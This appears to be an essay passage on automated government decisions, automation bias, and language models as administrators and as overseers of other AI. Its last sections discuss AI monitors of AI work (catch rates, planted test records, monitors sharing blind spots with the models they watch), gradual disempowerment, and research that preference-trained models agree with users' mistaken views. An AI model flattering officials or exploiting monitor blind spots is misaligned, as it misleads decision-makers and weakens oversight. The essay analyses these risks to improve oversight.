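In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under these rules. The fine is the second-largest GDPR penalty so far, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with persistently low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber denies ever automating a permanent removal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver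 suspensions*. It has stopped the practices the authority objected to, but it has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The case may not clarify how much review is enough, because the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions*.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by regulating the design of the system. Providers of high-risk systems, including many used for welfare and credit, must build them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that the person be able to remain aware of automation bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and credit,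 and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### The gap in British law

Since 5 February 2026 the United Kingdom has permitted most significant automated decisions, except those that use sensitive data such as health records, if the organisation offers safeguards. These safeguards, set out in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, let people get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

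Huq points out that none of this applies when an official takes a meaningful part in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced it. If software alone refuses a man's benefit, he has all four safeguards, but he has none of them if the software recommends refusal and an official reads his file for ten minutes and agrees. He still has whatever appeal rights the benefits law gives him. The distinction makes sense if the official would have noticed a mistake, but if she would have agreed with almost anything the software recommended, her review gives the man nothing in return for the safeguards he lost.

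### New laws in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand's Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill at its third reading in May 2026. According to the New Zealand Government (2026), the welfare ministry will automate straightforward decisions that "do not require discretion", giving case managers more time to spend with people. The minister also promised safeguards against bias and "appropriate human oversight". The Green Party (2026) objected that the bill allows automation of "any and all decisions on benefits". Both statements can be true, because a ministry can hold a broad power and promise to use it narrowly. But the people who run the system then decide which cases are straightforward, and they can mistake a complicated case for a straightforward one if nobody has asked about the facts that complicate it.

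Australia has openly authorised computers to make more kinds of decisions. In August 2026 its Parliament passed a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*). In July, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines the term as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind.

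Under the bill described in the memorandum, the agency's chief executive must first publish a decision tree, which the computer then applies. The chief executive therefore exercises judgment once, in advance, for everyone whose case fits the tree. The tree lists some circumstances that each make the answer yes and others that each make it no. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to identify, and a person decides any other case. For example, the program could approve a cheap aid that is on an approved list and fits the claimant's existing plan.

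The program's weakness is that it refers a case to a person only when the facts match none of the listed circumstances. If a claim matches circumstance E but also has an unusual feature that the tree does not mention, the program refuses it. Meehl's equation failed in the same way for the professor with the broken leg. A tree that can only approve claims is much safer, since its mistakes cost the scheme money but leave nobody without help.

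In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) recommended allowing automated discretion only where it clearly benefits the person concerned. They thought the bill, as introduced, was the first in Australia to expressly authorise such discretion. They noted that every example of automation in the original memorandum involved rejecting a claim, and they objected that the bill did not require oversight by ordinary staff.

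The government kept the chief executive responsible for correcting the program's mistakes, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says that existing rights of review remain. According to the department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a July amendment requires the agency to publish details of some automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. An independent review of the changes will follow in 2029. The later amendments summarised in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) do not mention automation. iTnews reported in July that the government had asked its Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions across all federal agencies. The Royal Commission on Robodebt had recommended considering such a law three years earlier.

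### When people miss a machine's mistakes

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the researchers told them that the instruments were always accurate. These students responded to only 59% of the events that the aid failed to announce, whereas students without the aid responded to 97%. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, students with the aid followed it about 65% of the time.

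The students had the information they needed to catch both kinds of mistake. Access to the file is therefore not enough if a reviewer has stopped reading it because the system is usually right. But the students had no stake in the result, and officials may behave differently.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three Dutch experiments on whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. Participants received a prediction along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily, and this was also true of the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype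 about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

These results suggest that too much deference is not limited to advice from machines, and that officials' attitudes can change after a public scandal. They do not show that officials check advice well, because an official who defers equally to experts and algorithms could still defer too much to both.

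Experts can also catch errors that nobody has warned them about. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had spoken to the people reporting the neglect and could look up the family's records, which gave them grounds to doubt the score.

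Advice from language models may be harder to check because it comes with reasons. In a 2025 trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The doctors had completed about 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others.

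The trial was small, and OpenAI has since released much better models. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people will not necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain. If a doctor sees a wrong answer once a year instead of once a week, she has less reason to expect one and less practice at recognising it. The result also raises a concern about Article 14, which relies partly on reviewers being aware of automation bias. Errors in the advice affected these doctors even though they had learned to evaluate AI output.

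### Judges who receive risk scores

Judges who receive risk scores often ignore them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, where judges began to receive scores for many nonviolent offenders in 2002. The state hoped to keep the lowest-risk quarter of prison-bound offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the change, and compared defendants just above and below the cut-off, who differ little except in the recommendation.

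The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason was that the formula rated young people as risky, because they reoffend more, while judges continued to treat them leniently. This leniency was an error if the purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime, but if a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old, the judges were considering something the score left out. Counting how often judges depart from a score cannot show which view is right.

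A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores and required judges to give a reason for overriding it. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with more white residents also responded more strongly to the new default. The law therefore widened the racial gap in bail, even though the default was the same for everyone with the same score.

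In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the score by comparing cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. She estimates that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions about 40% more common in borderline cases. She suggests that it protected judges from blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. This supports Power's theory about blame, but here the protection led to more freedom for defendants, presumably because fear of blame had made some judges too strict.

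In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial in which judges saw a risk score and a recommendation in only some cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, reports that the recommendations did not make bail decisions more accurate, but that replacing the judges with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate. The simulations of New York's courts had suggested the opposite. Both results could be correct, because Dane County used a simple points scale and the New York researchers used a much richer model. A legislature that removed the judges' override because of the New York study could make bail decisions worse in a court like Dane County's.

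### Green's argument against human oversight

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran a series of online experiments on how people use risk scores. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), 554 participants predicted whether real defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. Participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. They could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were. The score also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

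*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment relevant to the claim that pursuing safety displaces other aims. Its 2,140 participants decided either whether to release defendants or whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made their predictions more accurate, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the loan task they became more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. In the bail task they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. A person with full power to override the system can therefore still decide by a narrower standard, because the screen shows only one consideration as a number.

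None of these participants was a judge or loan officer, and judges in Virginia remained concerned for young defendants despite the scores. The experiments show that a score can change what people weigh, but not how often this happens with trained officials.

Green drew a political conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. His argument runs as follows:

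1. These policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and to decide when to depart from it.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore do not protect the public from bad algorithms.
4. They also make it easier to adopt such algorithms, because an agency can answer critics by pointing to the person in charge.
5. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of those who chose or built the system.

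The fourth and fifth steps fit some cases well. Australia's health department blamed assessors for bad results from the Integrated Assessment Tool, although the assessors could not change a funding level. The second step is too general. Staff in Allegheny County did catch errors, and Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that they also made the system fairer. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between investigation rates for Black and white children, and the staff's decisions reduced it to 9 points. Green's evidence is strongest against a policy that merely assumes reviewers will succeed.

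A reviewer may also fail because the software has removed the option she needs. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a risk tool that American immigration officers use when deciding whether to detain people. The agency deleted "release" from the tool's possible recommendations, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. The agency treated the deletion as a software change and never put it to public comment. Talbert also worries about a program that leads disability examiners through a fixed series of screens and produces the official explanation of each decision. If the screens leave no room for a legally valid line of reasoning, a court reviewing the explanation cannot see that the examiner was unable to use that reasoning.

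### When review does more harm than good

A reviewer corrects some wrong results and spoils some right ones. Let e be the share of a system's results that are wrong, c the share of wrong results that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right results that she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

ce > f(1 − e), that is, if c/f > (1 − e)/e.

To reduce the number of errors, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one when 10% of results are wrong, and more than 49 times as likely when 2% are wrong. Reviewers therefore have to become more discerning as a system improves, but automation bias tends to make them less so.

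This does not mean that accurate systems need no review, because the office can choose which cases to look at. Suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong results she sees and overturns 10% of the right ones. If people contest 100 results, and 40 of those are wrong, the same reviewer does harm in one arrangement and good in the other:

| | Wrong results corrected | Right results overturned | Wrong results left |
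|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Review of all 1,000 claims | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Review of the 100 contested claims | 24 | 6 | 82 |

This is a good argument for the right to contest a decision, which the GDPR and Article 22C both provide. But sixty people with wrong results never asked for a review, so an office that relies on complaints would miss them. It could find more of these errors by also reviewing cases in which the system's information is old or contradictory.

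The table counts every error equally, although wrongly refusing a wheelchair matters more than wrongly granting a slightly better one. Anyone who thinks claimants have a right to be heard by a person may also accept a few extra errors to protect that right, just as courts accept the cost of hearings that rarely change the result.

### Three proposals for better review

Green proposes doing most of the work before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that its reviewers can do what the policy expects of them. The public would then have to approve the plan. An agency could test its reviewers by planting known mistakes among ordinary cases, as Qazi and colleagues did, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Australia's seven days' notice informs the public but does not require public approval or any such test.

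This proposal would have stopped a scheme like Robodebt if officials had reported the results honestly. It is less useful once a system is running, because reviewers change their habits, as judges in Virginia did. It would also delay good systems. If existing staff make more mistakes than the algorithm would, the delay harms claimants, so the agency should test its present method by the same standard.

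The second proposal is to require officials to give reasons when they depart from the output, as Sunstein recommends for cost-benefit analysis. The reasons give a supervisor something to check and can reveal what a formula leaves out. If thirty assessors in a month note that a client looks after a disabled son, the designers learn that they need another question. But Kentucky asked its judges for reasons, and they still departed from the default more often for Black defendants. The requirement also makes agreement the easier choice, because an official with forty files can accept an output with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it. Asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases she accepts would make the burden more even and show whether she had read the file.

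Huq's proposal addresses the gap in British law. He relies on a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them. The secretary thought the council could not select pupils in time because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. In Lord Diplock's view, the secretary had not found out whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers.

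The duty to take reasonable steps to obtain the information that a decision requires comes from this case. Huq argues that an authority relying heavily on an AI recommendation must inquire into the system as well as the claimant, including whether the system is suitable for this kind of decision and how reliable it is. An individual official could hardly investigate a model before each decision, but her department could do so once and tell staff where the model performs badly. The duty would apply even if an official took a meaningful part in the decision, so an authority could not escape it by adding a reviewer.

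The main limit of the duty to gather enough information is that courts enforce it weakly, intervening only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this standard is demanding enough for AI, and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more important information about that system becomes. Either way, somebody has to bring a case, and a claimant who does not know that software recommended the refusal is unlikely to do so. If an official was meaningfully involved in the decision, Article 22C does not entitle the claimant to be told about the software.

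All three proposals also depend on how long a reviewer can spend on each file. Spending five minutes on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly reviews would have taken about 1,670 hours a week, or 45 full-time staff working 37 hours each. Spending half an hour on each, which might be enough to telephone an employer, would have taken 270 staff. An office that automates to save money has a strong incentive to choose the shorter reviews.

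## Language models as administrators and as overseers of AI, 2023 to 2026

An official may need half an hour to telephone an employer, but a language model can read a claimant's whole file in seconds and draft a letter giving reasons. An office that lacks the time for long reviews can therefore now have software read the claimant's documents instead of a form or a score.

Earlier systems could use only what someone had already turned into data. Australia's aged-care tool cannot give a client more money because she looks after a disabled son unless one of its questions covers this. A language model can take the son into account if the assessor's notes mention him anywhere. An agency could tell the model in ordinary words to consider everything that affects how much help the client needs. The agency would then be delegating a task that officials do by judgment, without first writing a rule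 for it.

### What happens to measurement

Using a language model to decide cases would skip the two middle steps of the causal claim, in which a measure becomes a fixed rule and software runs the rule. An agency could go straight from wanting to prevent harm or clear a backlog to delegating the decision. People who mainly object to reducing claimants to numbers would have less to complain about, but those who think a person should decide would object just as much.

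When a language model decides claims, much of the measurement shifts from the claimant to the software, because a careful agency will want to know how often the model is wrong. Suppose independent officials decide a random sample of 400 of 20,000 claims again and disagree with the model on 20. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a margin of about two percentage points, so roughly 1,000 of the 20,000 decisions are probably wrong. The agency can correct the 20 errors it found, but it doesn't know which other decisions are wrong. It also has to decide what counts as an error. If it uses past decisions as the standard because they are already on file, a model that repeats officials' old mistakes will look accurate.

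One common way to train language models is to have people compare answers and to reward the kind they prefer. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that this makes the raters' approval, rather than truth, the target of training, and cites research in which models agreed with users' mistaken opinions. An official who asks a model to summarize a claim and adds that it looks fraudulent may therefore get a summary that supports her suspicion.

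These forms of measurement make delegation safer or affect its results, but they do not cause an agency to delegate. An agency in a hurry could adopt a language model without measuring anything.

### American agencies and three kinds of decision

The White House budget office's inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI at federal agencies (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). It classes 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact. The inventory covers many kinds of AI and counts uses rather than decisions, so these totals do not show how many claims language models help decide. In April 2025 the office told agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI".

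Over the same period the government was cutting its expert staff. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Human experts were losing independence while agencies were adopting more AI, so technocracy can weaken even as delegation to software grows.

Caputo's case for language models rests largely on the volume of work agencies face. The Social Security Administration decides millions of disability claims a year. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one limit on fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 public comments. Caputo traces much of this burden to a problem that began with railway regulation in 1887. Judges and legislators could not follow the reasoning of expert agencies, so they checked procedures and records instead, and the procedures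 accumulated. He thinks language models could make the reasoning easier to follow.

He does not want models to decide everything. He sorts decisions partly by how far they turn on values:

| Kind of decision | Example | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Applying fairly definite criteria to many cases | Disability benefits | Process claims, flag unusual ones and explain results |
| Making technical rules | Air-quality limits | Summarise and explain evidence without replacing experts |
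| Choosing between values | Drug safety against patients' access to drugs | Set out the options, but not choose |

Caputo warns of "values laundering", in which a choice that voters could dispute looks like the neutral output of a machine. Routine decisions contain such choices too. For example, Dutch officials applied the rule that took back a family's whole childcare benefit in thousands of ordinary cases. Caputo would partly address this by requiring agencies to record how they set parameters such as the error rates they tolerate. But a language model may have no parameter for the choice. It might treat missing receipts more harshly than late forms without anyone having chosen that, and the agency would find out only by testing.

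Caputo also argues that a court could correct a model more effectively than it can correct a large staff. If one of several thousand examiners is biased, a successful appeal may change only one decision, whereas an improvement to a shared model affects every later case. A new fault in the model would also affect every later case, which is the danger of uniform errors that British actuaries described in 1853.

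### Whether written reasons answer the charge of opacity

Many claimants receive a form letter that cites a regulation and little else. Caputo thinks a language model could cheaply write a more useful one. In his example, the letter tells an applicant that her medical evidence did not show she was unable to do sedentary work. It lists jobs that an expert thinks she could still do, and explains what evidence she would need on appeal. She could then dispute a particular finding, which is much of what Danaher wants for people affected by an automated decision.

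The letter may also be persuasive but wrong. Caputo warns that a model can cite evidence that is not in the file, or factors that did not affect the result. Niu cites 2024 tests in which leading legal research tools produced false material roughly 17% to 33% of the time, though Caputo says such errors have been declining. American law requires agencies to give their true reasons, but a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any outcome. Human officials also misreport their reasons, as judges deciding bail did, so it would be unfair to compare the model with a perfectly honest official.

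An agency can test whether the reasons a model gives for refusing claims are accurate. Suppose 100 letters say that a claim failed because there was no medical report. The agency adds a suitable report to each file and runs the model again. If the model now approves 60 claims, the other 40 letters omitted another reason for the refusal, and those claimants would have been refused again after sending a report.

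Even a letter that passes this test can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a model refuses a foreign applicant because one month's childcare receipt is missing. The reason is true and the law allows it, so she has no obvious ground for appeal. But if the model usually approves Dutch applicants who are missing one receipt, the letter does not explain why she was treated differently. She cannot discover the difference from her own file. Someone has to compare many cases, as in the audits that Kleinberg and his co-authors propose.

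Written reasons make decisions somewhat less opaque, mainly by exposing mistakes that a claimant can recognise from her own papers. Caputo proposes that courts rely more on audits. An agency would keep a record of each model's data, tests, error rates and changes. If independent auditors had checked the model, courts would presume that the technical part of its decisions was reasonable, but a claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors had missed.

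The agency would also have to give notice of any change to the model that significantly altered its results or the factors behind them. Under this rule, the American immigration agency could not have treated the removal of "release" from its risk tool as an ordinary software change.

Judging by Power's account of British inspectors, keeping a complete dossier might come to matter more under the scheme than making good decisions. Caputo expects the related complaint that he is adding procedure to a government he thinks already has too much. He replies that one audit can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight may grow more slowly than the complexity of agencies' work. He accepts that his proposal fails if auditing costs grow in proportion to the complexity of the models.

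### Control over what officials see

A claimant can at least compare the letter with her own papers. The official who approves it may see only what the software has selected from the file. Niu calls the resulting loss of control the "Chancellor Trap", after the ministers and secretaries of imperial China who gained power over decisions that formally belonged to the emperor. Niu describes three ways in which this happened:

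- Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao showed the emperor a deer and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest were too frightened to contradict him.
- Under the Tang, court eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor came to decide which ones he saw first.
- Under the Ming, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor had too many to read and usually approved the proposal.

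Niu finds modern counterparts in models trained to please their users, in software that searches for documents, and in drafts that are easier to approve than to redo. The search is the hardest of these for an official to notice. Many systems turn the question and each document into lists of numbers, then give the language model only the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. Suppose a file has 60 documents, and the system selects the ten that best match the question "Can she do sedentary work?" A neighbour's letter saying the claimant has to lie down every hour may rank eleventh because it never mentions work. The model then summarises the ten documents correctly, and the official has no reason to suspect the most important one is missing.

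As a remedy, Niu proposes recording which documents the system found but left out, and why, so that reviewers can look for patterns. This would not require access to the model's internals. An office could also give the model the whole file when it is short enough. Niu's other proposals are to slow high-stakes approvals, to attach a counter-argument to each draft, and to let safety staff who are independent of the developers block a release.

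Niu also tests whether digital government makes AI failures less visible, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's score rose on a United Nations index of online public services, the country was less likely to have any entry the following year in a database of publicly reported AI incidents. A rise of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 index went with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. The estimate is imprecise, and a second version of the test relies on only six countries. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish a government that hides its failures from one that prevents them. Because the index measures online services in general, the result is weak evidence about language models.

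Robodebt fits the theory less well than Niu suggests. Niu presents it as hiding the harm from the government, but the government kept averaging incomes for more than two years after the press had reported the complaints and a tribunal member had ruled against the method. The Chancellor Trap does not explain why ministers ignore a scandal reported in the press, though it can explain why an official approves a bad draft.

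### Competition as a cause of delegation

Niu's officials lose control because they have too much to read. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a broader pressure, which is competition between organisations. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people's interests fairly well.
2. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
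3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. AI may also pursue more effectively the goals that these systems already reward at people's expense.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to others, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. People could end up permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens than one that depends on their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect businesses that insist on close human supervision to lose to those that do not. Neither outcome requires an AI system to seek power or an official to prefer numbers to judgment.

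This explanation competes with the causal claim, since delegation would spread even if nobody were pursuing safety. But the pursuit of safety could add to the pressure to delegate. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, one critic quotes the prediction that institutions may come to regard human decisions as wasteful or even dangerous, and try to minimize them. The critic thinks that view would be reasonable if AI were both more capable than people and reliably on their side, and compares keeping people in charge in that case to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

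The critic mainly objects that the argument works only if AI fails to do what people want, and that otherwise a few people end up holding most of the power. The critic argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the capital that earned the income, and governments could tax anything that AI systems earned. The leaders of the main countries and companies could ask a truthful AI system whether they were losing control, and if they were, they would have strong reasons to stop it. The critic guesses that if AI did what people wanted, an extreme concentration of power would be ten times as likely as the disempowerment of everybody.

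This is a good objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it would be little comfort to someone claiming benefits. If control stayed only with officials and the owners of AI companies, she would have no more say than before, and possibly less.

A reply, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, argues that critics move the problem from one social system to another when they say that states can regulate the economy and that culture can influence states. In its view, all of these systems would be coming to depend less on people at the same time.

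Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that restrains it. He argues that it leaves out conflict and organised opposition, and so resembles older theories in which technology develops by its own logic. The welfare cases partly support him, since Australians protested, went to court and ended Robodebt's use of averaging. But that took years and depended on people who could vote, sue and attract journalists' attention. Kulveit and colleagues expect such influence to weaken as institutions need people less.

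### Using AI to manage the risks of AI

Companies that develop AI face a similar choice. Several have safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or hold a model back. These thresholds depend on what a model can do, such as helping someone break into computer networks, rather than on a probability of harm, as the threshold for visiting a kitchen did. Setting one too low delays useful products and setting it too high exposes the public to danger, so the choice still depends on how bad each error would be.

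An earlier paper, *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025), examines whether AI could help make such choices. It draws on American administrative law, because Congress also gives power to agencies that know more than it does and may not share its aims. Congress must give an agency a principle to follow, and courts expect Congress to authorize the agency clearly before it settles a question of major importance. The agency must give its true reasons and hear from the public. These limits let Congress use the agency's expertise without giving up all control.

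Under a similar arrangement, a company could tell a model which harms it wants to prevent and have the model propose the threshold at which a new system needs a full safety evaluation. The model would explain its proposal, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. A model could also suggest how to divide staff and computing time among red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a system cause harm. Caputo suggests that people might need to design the most critical thresholds themselves, or at least closely instruct and supervise the AI.

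The argument for delegation here is that there is too much relevant evidence, from biology to cybersecurity, and it changes too fast for a small team to follow. But Niu's history suggests that an executive with little time may approve the model's proposals as readily as the Ming emperors approved their secretaries'. The comparison with agencies is also imperfect. Officials can object publicly or testify against their superiors, and Robodebt's computing staff warned of errors before the scheme began. A company that replaces its safety staff with a model loses people who might do the same.

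A capability threshold also needs a measure that works at the relevant level. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it reported, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an estimate of "at least 16 hours". With those tasks, a company could use the measure for a 12-hour threshold but not a 40-hour one.

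In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it placed the model at that level. According to the causal claim, measuring risk will lead institutions away from human judgment. In this case the evidence was uncertain and no score settled the decision, so the company had to use judgment.

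A company can also use AI to measure how much of its work AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. A model can apply the same definition to far more work than a few employees could read, but it may share the blind spots of the model whose work it rates. If the company changes its rating model between two measurements, part of an apparent rise may come from the new model rating more generously. The company could check for both problems by having one model rate both months and asking people to rate a random sample. Using its own models could have made Anthropic's estimate too high or too low.

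The case for using AI is strongest in monitoring, because there is so much material to read. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to do too much work, too quickly, for people to supervise closely. Suppose a company's systems produce a million records of their work every day, and ten of those records contain evidence of something dangerous. If one person can read 100 records a day, reading them all would take 10,000 people. Ten people reading records at random would find such evidence about once every 100 days.

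Suppose a second AI system catches nine of the ten dangerous records and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless ones. People would then have about 1,009 records to read each day, and if they read carefully they would find the nine dangerous ones. But fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct, so tired readers might start to dismiss them all.

The tenth dangerous record would be among nearly 999,000 that nobody reads. If people checked a random 1,000 of those each day, they would find it about once in 1,000 days. The company could test its monitor more efficiently by planting records it knows are dangerous, but this tests only for dangers that somebody has thought of. A monitor built from the same model as the systems it watches might also miss faults that it shares with them.

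Caputo hopes that research into the internal workings of models will eventually let overseers check an AI system's reasoning more directly than they can check an official's. He says this research is young and its techniques are limited. Until then, an independent auditor could choose the planted records, so that the company does not set its own test.
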